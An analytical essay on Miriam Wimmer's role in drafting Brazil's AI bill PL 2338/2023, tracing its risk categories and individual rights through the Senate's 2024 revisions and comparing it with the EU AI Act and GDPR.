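# Miriam Wimmer's case for risk-based, rights-centred AI regulation in Brazil

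## Who is Miriam Wimmer, and where does Brazil's AI bill come from?

Miriam Wimmer is a Brazilian jurist and civil servant. She has sat on the board of the country's data protection agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), since it began work in November 2020. In 2022 she also served on a commission of jurists that the Senate asked to draft a general law on artificial intelligence. Their draft became PL 2338/2023 (PL for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate passed it in December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, ever since. The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and gives enforceable rights to the people they affect, a combination Wimmer has publicly defended.

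There is little record of Wimmer's personal views on the bill. She wrote the draft with seventeen other people and gave much of her later testimony on the ANPD's behalf, so an argument that looks like hers may be the commission's or the agency's.

Wimmer came to data protection from telecommunications. She is a career specialist at Anatel, the federal telecoms regulator, and worked on telecoms and digital policy at the ministry responsible for communications before she joined the ANPD's first board. Her academic writing is largely about how the state may use personal data. In 2021 she published an article with Danilo Doneda, a law professor who had helped write Brazil's data protection law. The article is about human intervention in automated decisions, which the AI bill also covers.

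### The data protection law and its agency

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), in force since 2020, governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. It is modelled on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The LGPD gave Brazilians some protection against decisions made by software before either house of Congress passed an AI bill.

At a seminar in June 2022, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explained to the commission how far that protection goes. Her talk is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the Senate's transcript. Regulators and courts read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban, with exceptions, on purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The LGPD has no such ban, but under its Article 20 a person can ask for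 a review of a purely automated decision that affects their interests, and ask what criteria and procedures were used. A company may refuse to disclose the criteria and procedures to protect its business secrets. The ANPD can audit the system for discrimination only after the company has refused.

Zanfir-Fortuna also described a case that shows a limit of data protection law. A company had used AI to detect emotions in recordings of customers' phone calls, so that it could call back the angriest and most impatient customers first. Hungary's data protection authority fined the company 650,000 euros in February 2022, but the firm that had built the emotion detector suffered no consequences. This is a fairly strong argument for a separate AI law, since data protection duties fall mainly on whoever handles the data. The commission's draft, finished six months after this talk, put duties on both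 the supplier of a system and the organisation that uses it.

The ANPD, which enforces the LGPD, started as an "authority" and is now a regulatory agency. Rodrigues and Carrara (2026), in *ANPD como agência reguladora marca amadurecimento da proteção de dados*, welcomed the change because it widens the ANPD's capacity to inspect. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, counted 412 staff in October 2026, up from 50 in 2021, though nearly all were on loan from other parts of government or on temporary contracts.

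The ANPD's results have grown more slowly. In six years it opened 36 proceedings that could end in a penalty and finished eight. Twenty-one of the 36 concerned organisations that had not answered the agency when it checked whether they had a data protection officer and a contact channel for the public. Its most prominent penalty is the R$153.7 million fine it imposed in August 2026 on ByteDance Brasil, the company behind TikTok, over the company's handling of children's data. By October, the agency had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its rule-making agenda for 2025 and 2026. Rules on the use of AI were among those still pending.

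These figures matter for the AI bill because the version the Senate passed would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI supervision in Brazil. Wimmer is therefore arguing for a law that would enlarge the body she helps to run. That is a reason to check her claims about what the agency can handle against its actual output. It doesn't make her arguments wrong, and after six years of applying the LGPD she knows things about enforcement that outside critics don't.

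### How the commission worked

By early 2022 Congress was considering three AI bills. The best known was PL 21/2020, a short bill of general principles that the Chamber had passed the year before. On 17 February 2022 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission of jurists to write a single text to replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, was its rapporteur, the member who compiles and presents the text.

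Senado Federal (2022) published Cueva's list of the other sixteen members, which includes Wimmer, Doneda and the consumer-law scholar Cláudia Lima Marques. The commission was due to finish in 120 days but received an extension in July. Wimmer had a dual role from the beginning. In a speech that Senado Federal transcribed, the speaker greeted the members and said that Wimmer was also there representing the ANPD.

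Mendes described the method when she presented the final report on 1 December 2022, in a session recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). The commission first met on 30 March. It spent April and May on public hearings, where it heard more than 50 experts on subjects that ranged from regulatory models to bias and unacceptable risks. It also received over a hundred written submissions from companies, government bodies, academics, civil society groups and private individuals. On 18 May the members divided into five subgroups:

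- concepts, foundations and principles
- rights and governance rules
- risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of what a system could do to people's rights)
- measures to encourage innovation
- supervision and enforcement

Each subgroup studied its subject and proposed chapters for the draft. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June.

Lawyers alone arguably should not write a law about software. Teki Akuetteh, a Ghanaian lawyer who had been the first head of her country's data protection commission, made a similar point at the seminar when she told the jurists to bring in engineers and AI specialists as well as privacy and human rights experts. The jurists' commission did hear some technical people. The Senado Federal's hearings programme includes two computer scientists, Ig Bittencourt of the Federal University of Alagoas and Tanara Lauschner of the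 Federal University of Amazonas, but neither had a vote on the text.

The closing session lasted 48 minutes. Mendes explained that the draft rested on rights for affected people, graded levels of risk, and governance duties for the firms and public bodies that supply or use AI. The draft left the choice of a supervising authority to the executive. The members approved the report without dissent right after she presented it. After the vote, one member, Juliano Maranhão, pointed out that the commission had deliberately set aside the environmental impact of AI, its effect on jobs, and public investment in the technology. Mendes said she had not expected unanimity and insisted that the report was a collective work, not hers.

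Cueva described the text a little differently, as a consensus, or at least the average of the opinions the commission had gathered. Every member could vote for such a text even if none of them would have written quite the same thing alone. So the vote shows that Wimmer accepted the text as a whole, but not which parts she fought for and which she merely tolerated.

### Wimmer's part in it

Mendes gave special thanks to five members for the extra work of coordinating the subgroups: Doneda, Wimmer, Clara Iglesias Keller, Bruno Bioni and Mariana Valente. She named the coordinators and the five subjects at different points in her speech and never said who coordinated which. A second account from Senado Federal gives the two lists together but doesn't pair them either, and neither account indicates that the lists follow the same order. Wimmer's subgroup is therefore unidentified. This matters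 because a coordinator of "rights and governance rules" would have a much stronger claim to the rights half of the bill than a coordinator of "measures to encourage innovation".

Her other visible work was moderating. She and Keller ran the hearing on foundations and principles, and on 10 June 2022 she chaired the seminar's panel on data protection and AI, which Mendes joined remotely.

Wimmer expressed very few views of her own on that panel, although it is the obvious source for her thinking at the drafting stage. After Zanfir-Fortuna's talk, she said the GDPR's statement that data processing should serve humanity had particularly caught her attention. Later Mendes asked all the speakers a question, which Wimmer restated in English when Zanfir-Fortuna could not follow the Portuguese. Data protection law tells organisations to collect data for a specific purpose and to collect no more than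 they need. The question was whether those principles are incompatible with AI, whether lawmakers should rethink them, or whether they can stay as they are.

The question is hard because developers of AI systems often want as much data as possible for purposes they can't yet name. The speakers disagreed. Zanfir-Fortuna thought the old principles were compatible with AI but needed a supplement, such as checks on a system before it reaches the market or impact assessments that look for discrimination. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, said he was very sceptical and argued that one cannot rely on data protection alone. Akuetteh thought the principles still had a role wherever AI handles personal data but could not cover every use of AI. Wimmer thanked them and took no side. The question was Mendes's, so it isn't evidence of what Wimmer believed. The transcript of the closing session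 in December contains no remarks from Wimmer.

### From draft to stalled bill

The commission gave its report to Pacheco in December 2022, and in 2023 he filed the draft under his own name as PL 2338/2023. A temporary Senate committee then reworked it, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur, while industry groups pressed for lighter obligations. The full Senate passed the revised bill on 10 December 2024. It differed somewhat from the text Wimmer had voted for, most clearly in the choice of supervisor. The jurists had left that choice to the executive, but the senators gave the coordinating role to the ANPD.

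In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the Progressistas party, as rapporteur. Outside groups again sent in their views. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and training organisation co-founded by Bioni, Wimmer's former colleague on the commission, submitted *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025).

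The government added a companion bill in December 2025 to deal with the public bodies that would supervise AI. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise executive bodies. A bill that began in the Senate could therefore be challenged in court if it gave such bodies new tasks, and a bill from the government avoids that problem.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that the Chamber was still writing its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta's caution makes sense because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes and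 restore its own wording. Without a prior deal, the Chamber's version might not survive.

No deal was reached in time, and by mid-July the vote had moved to after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) complained that companies now faced a legal vacuum on AI in general and strict, immediate demands from the electoral court. During the campaign Ribeiro kept arguing that Brazil should lead in the new digital economy, as PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported in August. On 1 October Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Attached bills are considered together in Brazil, so the rapporteur has to deal with all of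 them.

No vote on PL 2338/2023 had been reported by early December 2026. The Chamber passed a separate bill on big technology companies at the start of that month. Vilanova (2026) explained in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that this bill concerns competition and would stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The AI bill will not lapse when the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from the usual shelving of pending bills.

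Wimmer may well have left the ANPD before the Chamber votes. Santiago (2026), in *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog*, wrote that her term ends on 15 December 2026 and saw no guarantee that anyone would fill the post by the end of the year, though temporary appointees could step in. The agency's first president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, left in November, and at the end of that month Iagê Miola was signing its orders as interim president (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*).

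Brazil's president nominates the ANPD's directors and the Senate confirms them. President Lula won re-election in October, and the government wants to speed up its nominations to the regulatory agencies before a new Senate with a right-wing majority takes office, according to VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026). As of early December, the government had not announced a successor to Wimmer.

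## Why does she want risk categories and individual rights in the same law?

The main record of Wimmer's argument is her testimony to a Senate committee on 24 October 2023, in Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). She presented the view of the ANPD, which was about to publish it as Technical Note 16/2023, a preliminary analysis of PL 2338/2023 by its technology and research staff.

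Wimmer's central claim was that the AI bill extends a method Brazil already uses. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, gives people rights to explanation and review, and requires companies and public bodies to assess the risks of what they do with personal data and adopt safeguards to match. The AI bill also has both parts. Wimmer likened its algorithmic impact assessment to the LGPD's data protection impact report, in which an organisation describes data processing that could harm people's rights and the measures it takes against that harm. She also pointed to the duty to report security incidents, the coordination between regulators and the public consultations required before new rules.

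Answering questions from the public later in the hearing, she said the LGPD doesn't forbid the use of personal data but encourages responsible use, and an AI law should likewise reconcile innovation with people's rights. She added that the settings with the greatest risks to individuals are also those where organisations use personal data intensively. The bill's 2023 list of high-risk uses mostly supports this. By a rough count, 12 of the 14 uses depend at least partly on data about particular people. The clear exceptions are critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity networks, and self-driving vehicles, where the danger is mainly physical.

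This argument from precedent makes the combination look familiar and workable, but it doesn't explain why either part would fail alone. The bill also goes further than "extension" suggests. The LGPD mostly lets the ANPD decide whether to ask for an impact report, while the bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for every high-risk system. The LGPD also has no list of forbidden technologies or high-risk uses.

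### Why an accurate system may still need a human

Wimmer's academic work offers a better reason for combining risk categories with individual rights. In *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas* (2021), Wimmer and fellow lawyer Doneda distinguish two ways an AI decision can fail. One is ordinary error. Their example is a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept mistaking a bald official's head for the ball. Biased training data belongs in this category too, since better data and engineering can reduce the harm.

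The other kind of failure can occur even when the error rate is low. Some decisions depend on compassion, or on moral judgements about which people reasonably disagree. The article's examples include prison sentences, the allocation of hospital beds and the choice of targets in war. Wimmer and Doneda ask whether it is legitimate to leave such decisions entirely to a system, however well it performs. They conclude that human intervention can be an ethical requirement in itself, as well as a way to catch mistakes.

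They want the amount of human intervention to vary from case to case. More is needed when a decision has a greater effect on fundamental rights, carries a higher risk of discrimination or is harder to reverse. Less is needed when a system has little potential impact, or when people can audit it and understand its decisions. They also argue that explanation and review support each other. A person needs an explanation to contest a decision properly, and a reviewer has to be able to explain the criteria behind the new decision.

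This suggests why one law might need both parts. Risk categories can set how much scrutiny a system gets, while rights give people something that a low error rate can't replace. That link to the bill is an inference, because Wimmer and Doneda wrote before the Senate created the commission of jurists. Part of their reasoning is also dated, because it relied on the difficulty of teaching computers to pick up things like tone of voice, which AI systems now handle far better than in 2021. Their argument about legitimacy is unaffected, since it doesn't depend on machines being bad at the task.

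### How the 2023 bill works

*Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) is the version closest to the commission's draft. Before a system goes on the market or into service, its supplier must make a preliminary assessment of its level of risk and keep a record of the result (Article 13). In the session that Senado Federal transcribed, Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, called this assessment simple because the supplier only has to check whether the system is on the high-risk list. The supervising authority can then reclassify the system.

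Article 14 bans a few uses as excessive risk: subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people, and abusive "universal" scoring of citizens by the state. Article 15 would let the police use continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only under a specific federal law, with a judge's authorisation, and for limited purposes such as finding missing people.

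The high-risk list in Article 17 covers uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit rating, medical diagnosis and criminal investigation. The authority could add to it after public consultation. All suppliers and operators (the organisations that use the systems) have basic duties on transparency, security and data management. For high-risk systems, they have further duties, including documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, measures against bias, human oversight and the algorithmic impact assessment.

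Mendes told the commission that the rights apply whatever the system's level of risk, as long as the system affects the person. But people can contest a decision or ask for human review only if it has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on their interests. These two rights therefore depend on how the decision affects the individual, while companies' duties depend mainly on the type of use. A person could challenge a damaging decision even if the supplier had correctly classed the system as low risk.

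### What the Senate changed

The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 keeps both the risk categories and the individual rights, but it limits three of those rights to high-risk systems.

| Right | 2023 bill | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Any risk level, with a detailed notice before use (Arts. 5 and 7) | Any risk level, but a simpler notice that the person is dealing with AI (Art. 5) |
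| Explanation | Any risk level, within 15 days, extendable once (Arts. 5 and 8) | High risk only, within a "reasonable" period (Arts. 6 and 7) |
| Contest and review | Any risk level, if the effect is significant (Arts. 5 and 9) | High risk only (Art. 6) |
| Human participation or review | Any risk level; review on request if the effect is significant (Arts. 5 and 10) | High risk only (Art. 6) |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Any risk level (Arts. 5 and 12) | Any risk level (Art. 5) |
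| Privacy and data protection | Any risk level (Art. 5) | Any risk level (Art. 5) |

The three restricted rights are the ones a person would use to challenge a particular decision. The 2023 bill also required a final human decision wherever an AI decision could endanger life or be hard to reverse (Article 11), a rule that is missing from the Senate's chapter on rights.

Classification therefore matters much more in the Senate's version, yet the senators made the preliminary assessment optional. Article 12 treats it as good practice, and a company that does it can receive benefits such as faster handling of its paperwork. The duties for high-risk systems apply even if nobody has assessed the system. But an affected person who asks for an explanation may first have to argue with the company about which category its system belongs to.

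The Senate had a fair reason to narrow the right to explanation. Read literally, the 2023 bill would have let a viewer require a streaming service to explain a film recommendation within 15 days. A more precise fix would have given the right to explanation the same threshold as the right to contest a decision, so that it depended on how seriously the decision affected the person.

The Senate text is weaker than the 2023 bill in some places but stricter in others. It bans autonomous weapons. It also bans systems that assess people's personality or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes, which the 2023 bill had listed as high risk.

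Wimmer testified more than a year before this vote, so her testimony can't be cited as support for the change. Her comparison with the LGPD fits the 2023 bill better, because Article 20 of the LGPD grants the right to a review regardless of risk category.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because an AI system it bought from a software firm gave her a low score. Most of the work the 2023 bill requires would have started long before she applied.

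The high-risk list included credit rating. The ban on universal scoring wouldn't have applied, because it covered only scoring by the state. The software firm and the bank would have had to test the system for accuracy, check the data for gaps and distortions, and keep automatic logs. People overseeing the system at the bank would have needed the power to ignore or reverse a score. A qualified, functionally independent team would have carried out the impact assessment. The team would have estimated how many people the system could harm and how badly, described the tests and countermeasures, and justified any remaining risk. The authority would have received the assessment, and the public could have read its conclusions, apart from trade secrets.

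Before using the system on her application, the bank would have to tell the woman that it used AI, what kinds of personal data went into the score and what part humans played in the decision. After the refusal, she could ask for the main factors behind it, the sources of the data and, where appropriate, the weight given to each criterion. The bank would have to answer free of charge within 15 days, or 30 in a complex case. If the system still listed a debt she had paid, she could have the record corrected. She could also contest an inference that rested on unreliable statistics or ignored her individual circumstances, and ask for a human to review the refusal. If the bank refused her request, she could go to the authority or to court.

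Without the rights, the bank might still have a well-tested system. But tests measure performance across thousands of applicants, so the results can be excellent even when one woman's file is wrong. Something like this happened with Brazil's emergency aid payments during the pandemic. At a hearing in May 2022, recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Jamila Venturini of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales described research on the programme by InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review. The programme helped a large part of the population, but outdated databases and registration errors excluded some people. Because there was no administrative appeal, people could challenge decisions only in court, and the courts were overloaded.

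The woman could still rely on Article 20 of the LGPD, which expressly covers decisions that define a person's credit profile. But if a loan officer looked at the score and then refused her, the bank could argue that the decision wasn't purely automated, so Article 20 didn't apply. The 2023 bill avoids this problem by covering recommendations and predictions as well as decisions. Article 20 also doesn't guarantee a human reviewer. The original 2018 law did, but the government removed that guarantee before the law took effect, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt to restore it.

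Without the risk duties, the woman could demand an explanation, but the bank might have no logs to base it on and a model that nobody had designed to be explainable. People who never complain would get no protection. The woman also couldn't detect a pattern from her own case. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 2% of reliable borrowers in most of the city and 6% in her neighbourhood. Every refusal there might come with a plausible explanation, and only a comparison across many applicants would reveal the difference.

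Her position is much less certain under the Senate text, because credit rating is no longer on the high-risk list. The consumer institute Idec (2024) called this omission a legislative gap in May 2024, when the Senate committee was still revising the bill. She could argue that a loan is an "essential" private service, a category that stayed on the list. The bank could reply that the 2023 list named essential services and credit rating separately, and that the senators kept only the first. Regulators could also add credit rating later. Unless they did, or a court accepted her argument, she would have the general rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, plus Article 20 of the LGPD. The example that best shows why risk categories and individual rights belong together may therefore fall outside much of the bill now before the Chamber.

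### Ferreira's objections

Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's national mint, spoke right after Wimmer at the October 2023 hearing. He praised the bill's attention to risks and rights but thought that parts of its design worked against each other. Wimmer spoke twice more, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, but didn't directly answer any of these objections. That doesn't show she had no answers, since the chair had asked the speakers to respond to the public's questions and then gave each two minutes to close.

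**Explainability can reduce accuracy.** Ferreira said that the most capable models are hard to explain because they have billions of parameters and many hidden layers. He said a law requiring explanations would push companies towards worse models, for mathematical rather than ideological reasons. He overstated this, because the loss of accuracy varies a lot by task. Credit scores typically use tables of figures such as income and past debts, and simple models often handle these about as well as complex ones. His point is stronger for medical images, where a less accurate model could miss a tumour.

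Wimmer did not answer this at the hearing. In their article, she and Doneda acknowledge the dispute over whether anyone can really explain complex models. They also offer a partial reply by treating explainability as one of several safeguards that can reduce the need for human intervention. Allowing an opaque but more accurate model under closer human review would be consistent with this view. The 2023 bill leaves less room for that trade-off because it gives people a right to an explanation in every case.

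**Limits on sensitive data can make bias harder to correct.** Models often do badly on groups that are scarce in their training data. Ferreira argued that developers need more sensitive data, such as people's race, to fix this, but the LGPD restricts its use. Companies can often justify using ordinary personal data by their "legitimate interest", but the LGPD doesn't accept that ground for sensitive data. Ferreira wanted a new legal ground for using sensitive data to fight discrimination.

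This is his best objection. A bank can't check whether it wrongly refuses more Black applicants than white ones unless it knows or can estimate who is Black. The conflict also appears in the 2023 bill, which requires companies to correct poor representation in their data and, in the preceding article, to minimise their use of personal data. Wimmer came closest to answering when she said that the LGPD encourages responsible data use, but that general principle doesn't establish which legal ground the bank may rely on. The LGPD may offer a more specific answer, because it allows the use of sensitive data to comply with a legal obligation. If the AI law obliged the bank to test for bias, that obligation could arguably justify using the data it needed. Congress would do better to state this in the law than leave banks to guess.

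**A law that defines AI by its techniques misses simple software.** The 2023 bill defines AI as a system that infers how to reach its objectives through machine learning, logic or knowledge representation. Ferreira pointed out that an employer can discriminate with a much simpler program, such as a filter that rejects every woman of childbearing age. He said the bill would not cover such explicit rules, which he considered the greatest danger of discrimination, though he offered no evidence for that ranking.

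Venturini gave the jurists a similar warning in May 2022. She told them that public bodies in Latin America used automated systems without machine learning that were also opaque and could violate people's rights, and she asked them to revisit the definitions in the bills then before Congress. When the jurists approved their draft, one member, Filipe Medon, said they had tried to regulate the technology's interactions with people rather than the technology itself. Their definition only partly achieves this. The words "logic and knowledge representation" could cover elaborate rule-based programs, but probably not a simple filter, which doesn't infer anything. The Senate's definition drops the list of techniques but still requires that a system "infers".

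Wimmer didn't respond to this point either, although she could have based a fairly good reply on the LGPD. Article 20 applies to a purely automated rejection however simple the software is, so the rejected woman could at least demand a review. An explicit rule is also easier to prove, once someone sees it, than a pattern in a trained model. But the AI bill's requirements for advance testing and impact assessment, which might have stopped the employer from using the filter, wouldn't apply to it.

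The 2023 bill assigns duties only to suppliers and operators. Ferreira objected that the chain is longer: one group publishes open-source code, a second company trains a model with it, a third sells access to a product and a fourth builds something new on top. The Senate partly met this objection by adding distributors and requiring companies in the chain to share the information they need to comply. Ferreira also doubted that a central authority could avoid overlapping with the regulators of each sector. Wimmer had already addressed this in her opening speech, where she proposed that sector regulators keep their powers and write their own AI rules, within general guidelines that a central authority would interpret. A permanent forum would bring the regulators together to settle their differences.

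## How does the Brazilian combination differ from the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is mainly a product-safety law. It bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems, much as European law does for lifts or medical devices. It gives affected people few rights, partly because they already had some under the GDPR. Brazil's 2023 bill combines risk-based duties and a full set of rights in one law, in addition to the LGPD.

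A fair comparison therefore sets the AI Act and the GDPR against the bill and the LGPD. Together with the LGPD, the 2023 bill gives an affected person more protection than European law does. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 is much closer to European law, and in one important case it is weaker.

The comparison in this section isn't Wimmer's. On 10 June 2022, as chair of the seminar panel, she called Zanfir-Fortuna's comparison of the GDPR and the LGPD very interesting, without elaborating. In her testimony of 24 October 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, she compared the bill with the LGPD. On 2 July 2024 she told journalists that a specific AI law could be an important step and that innovation could not come "at any cost". Congresso em Foco's account of those remarks includes no comparison with Europe.

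Wimmer's agency, the ANPD, used the EU AI Act as a benchmark. In May 2024 it proposed that the Brazilian bill's definition of AI should mention generated content, as the Act's definition does (ANPD, 2024).

| | EU AI Act | 2023 bill | Senate text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Ten (Art. 5) | Three, plus limits on police biometrics (Arts. 14 and 15) | Longer list, including autonomous weapons (Art. 13) |
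| Credit scoring | High risk (Annex III) | High risk (Art. 17) | Not listed |
| Risk classification | Supplier, who can claim an exemption (Art. 6) | Supplier, for every system (Art. 13) | Preliminary assessment optional (Art. 12) |
| Impact assessment | Some users of high-risk systems (Art. 27) | Every high-risk system | Every high-risk system |
| Explanation | Significant decisions based on most Annex III systems (Art. 86) | Any risk level (Art. 8) | High risk only (Arts. 6 and 7) |
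| Contest and human review | Not in the Act; GDPR Art. 22 covers purely automated decisions | Any risk level, if the effect is significant (Arts. 9 and 10) | High risk only (Art. 6) |

### Forbidden and high-risk uses

The common description of Brazil's bill as the more rights-centred of the two laws is hardest to defend on forbidden uses. The 2023 list closely follows the European Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, which also covered subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and police use of biometrics. European lawmakers then widened their list, but the Brazilian draft did not match the additions. The AI Act bans social scoring by companies as well as by the state. It also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In AGORA's unofficial English translation, *Brazil Federal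 Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), the bill's only specific rule on emotion recognition is a duty to tell people that they are exposed to it.

The bill is also looser than the AI Act on police biometrics. It would let Congress authorise continuous biometric identification in public spaces to prosecute any crime with a maximum sentence above two years. The AI Act allows live identification of suspects only for listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

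The Senate closed part of this gap. Its ban on predicting crime from someone's personality or past behaviour is broader than the European one, which applies only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The Senate also voted to ban AI systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material. About a year and a half later, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate such material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both EU bans apply from 2 December 2026, while Brazil's ban is still only in a bill.

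The high-risk lists in Annex III of the AI Act and Brazil's 2023 bill overlap heavily. Both cover hiring, education, essential services, credit, policing, border control and the courts. Annex III also includes the pricing of life and health insurance and systems meant to influence elections. The largest practical difference came later, when the Senate dropped credit rating from the Brazilian list.

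### Classification and impact assessment

Both laws start with the supplier's judgement of risk. In Europe, a supplier whose system falls within Annex III can still claim an exemption if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts documents. The supplier must record its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendment kept those duties but removed the summary of the supplier's reasons from the public register. A system that profiles people can't use the exemption, so credit scoring normally stays high risk.

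The 2023 bill requires a preliminary assessment of every system, even a spam filter. This creates a lot of paperwork for harmless products, but it leaves a record of each one. The Senate text lets a company skip the assessment and keep no record. The European rule seems the best of the three because it requires a written justification specifically when a company claims that a listed system is harmless.

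Brazil's bill goes further than the EU AI Act on impact assessments, because it requires one for every high-risk system and makes the conclusions public. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, organisations that score people's credit, and life and health insurers. A private employer that screens job applications with AI doesn't need one. Article 9 narrows the gap by making suppliers of all high-risk systems analyse risks to fundamental rights, but that analysis goes into technical files that the public can't read.

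The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of their GDPR impact assessments in the one under Article 27. Wimmer had noted a similar overlap between the bill's assessment and the LGPD's impact report, though she didn't suggest at the hearing that companies could reuse one for the other.

The EU has also created the explicit legal ground that Ferreira, the mint's data protection officer, wanted for using sensitive data to correct bias. The AI Act originally gave it to suppliers of high-risk systems, and the EU has now extended it to organisations that use those systems and to suppliers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. They can't pass it on, and they have to delete it once they have corrected the bias. Brazil could copy this provision without weakening anyone's rights.

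### What an affected person can demand

CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, describes the Brazilian bill as merging Europe's risk-based approach with a Brazilian tradition of individual and collective rights. This description is accurate for the 2023 text.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Brazil's 2023 version of the right is broader because it has no risk threshold. It also sets a 15-day deadline, while Article 86 sets none.

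The AI Act gives people no right to contest a decision or to have a human reconsider it. Under Article 85 anyone can complain to a supervisory authority that a company has broken the Act. The authority has to take the complaint into account in its work, but it doesn't have to settle the person's own case. (The two laws differ less on collective claims. The 2023 bill allows them in court, and Article 110 of the AI Act lets consumer organisations bring them under an existing EU directive.)

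The missing rights come from Article 22 of the GDPR. It allows a purely automated decision with serious effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If the decision rests on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Courts and regulators apply the GDPR to automated systems. In a 2022 seminar that the Senado Federal transcribed, Zanfir-Fortuna told the jurists about research on more than 70 cases, which included credit scoring, the screening of job applicants and the automated scoring of students.

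A company can try to escape Article 22 of the GDPR, like Article 20 of the LGPD, by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

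In Europe, the woman whose bank refused her a loan because of a low AI score could rely on the SCHUFA ruling and, once the high-risk rules apply, on Article 86, since Annex III names credit scoring. Under the Senate text, she would be left mainly with Article 20 of the LGPD unless a loan counts as an "essential" service. The Senate text would therefore protect her less than European law does, in a very common use of AI with serious consequences.

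The Senate's changes narrowed the gap on explanation, since both laws now confine it to high-risk systems. The Senate text still offers more protection when people and software decide together. If a recruiter considers an AI ranking and then rejects an applicant, the applicant could get an explanation in Europe under Article 86, but probably no right to a review, because a human played a real part in the decision. The Senate text would give the applicant both. This difference matters more as organisations use AI to advise their staff. The Senate text still offers much less than the 2023 bill did, so any claim that the Brazilian model is more rights-centred needs to specify the version.

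### Is Brazil copying Europe?

Ferreira raised this objection at the October 2023 hearing, when a member of the public asked how Brazil's rules would fit with international ones. He said that Stanford's AI index put the United States and China in the top tier of AI and Europe in the second. He thought Brazil was copying Europe when it should look at what the winners were doing. Loren Spíndola of ABES, the Brazilian software companies' association, had already told senators that the EU wasn't the only model, and had named the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as others. Abraão Balbino e Silva of Anatel, the telecoms regulator, added that no Western country had an AI law yet, so Brazil was following a text that Europe hadn't approved.

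Wimmer spoke straight after Ferreira but addressed other questions, according to Senado Federal. Her earlier argument that the bill extends the LGPD is the closest she came to a reply. If it is meant to explain where the bill's ideas came from, it only dates the borrowing from Europe a few years earlier, because the LGPD is modelled on the GDPR. Zanfir-Fortuna traced the ideas further back, to a 1978 French law that prohibited some automated decisions and let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind others. The bill's risk categories don't come from the LGPD, and its list of forbidden uses is clearly European.

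Wimmer's argument is stronger as a claim about whether the rules can work in Brazil. Brazilian companies, courts and officials have used the LGPD since 2020, and Congress drew on the GDPR when writing it but left out the ban on automated decisions.

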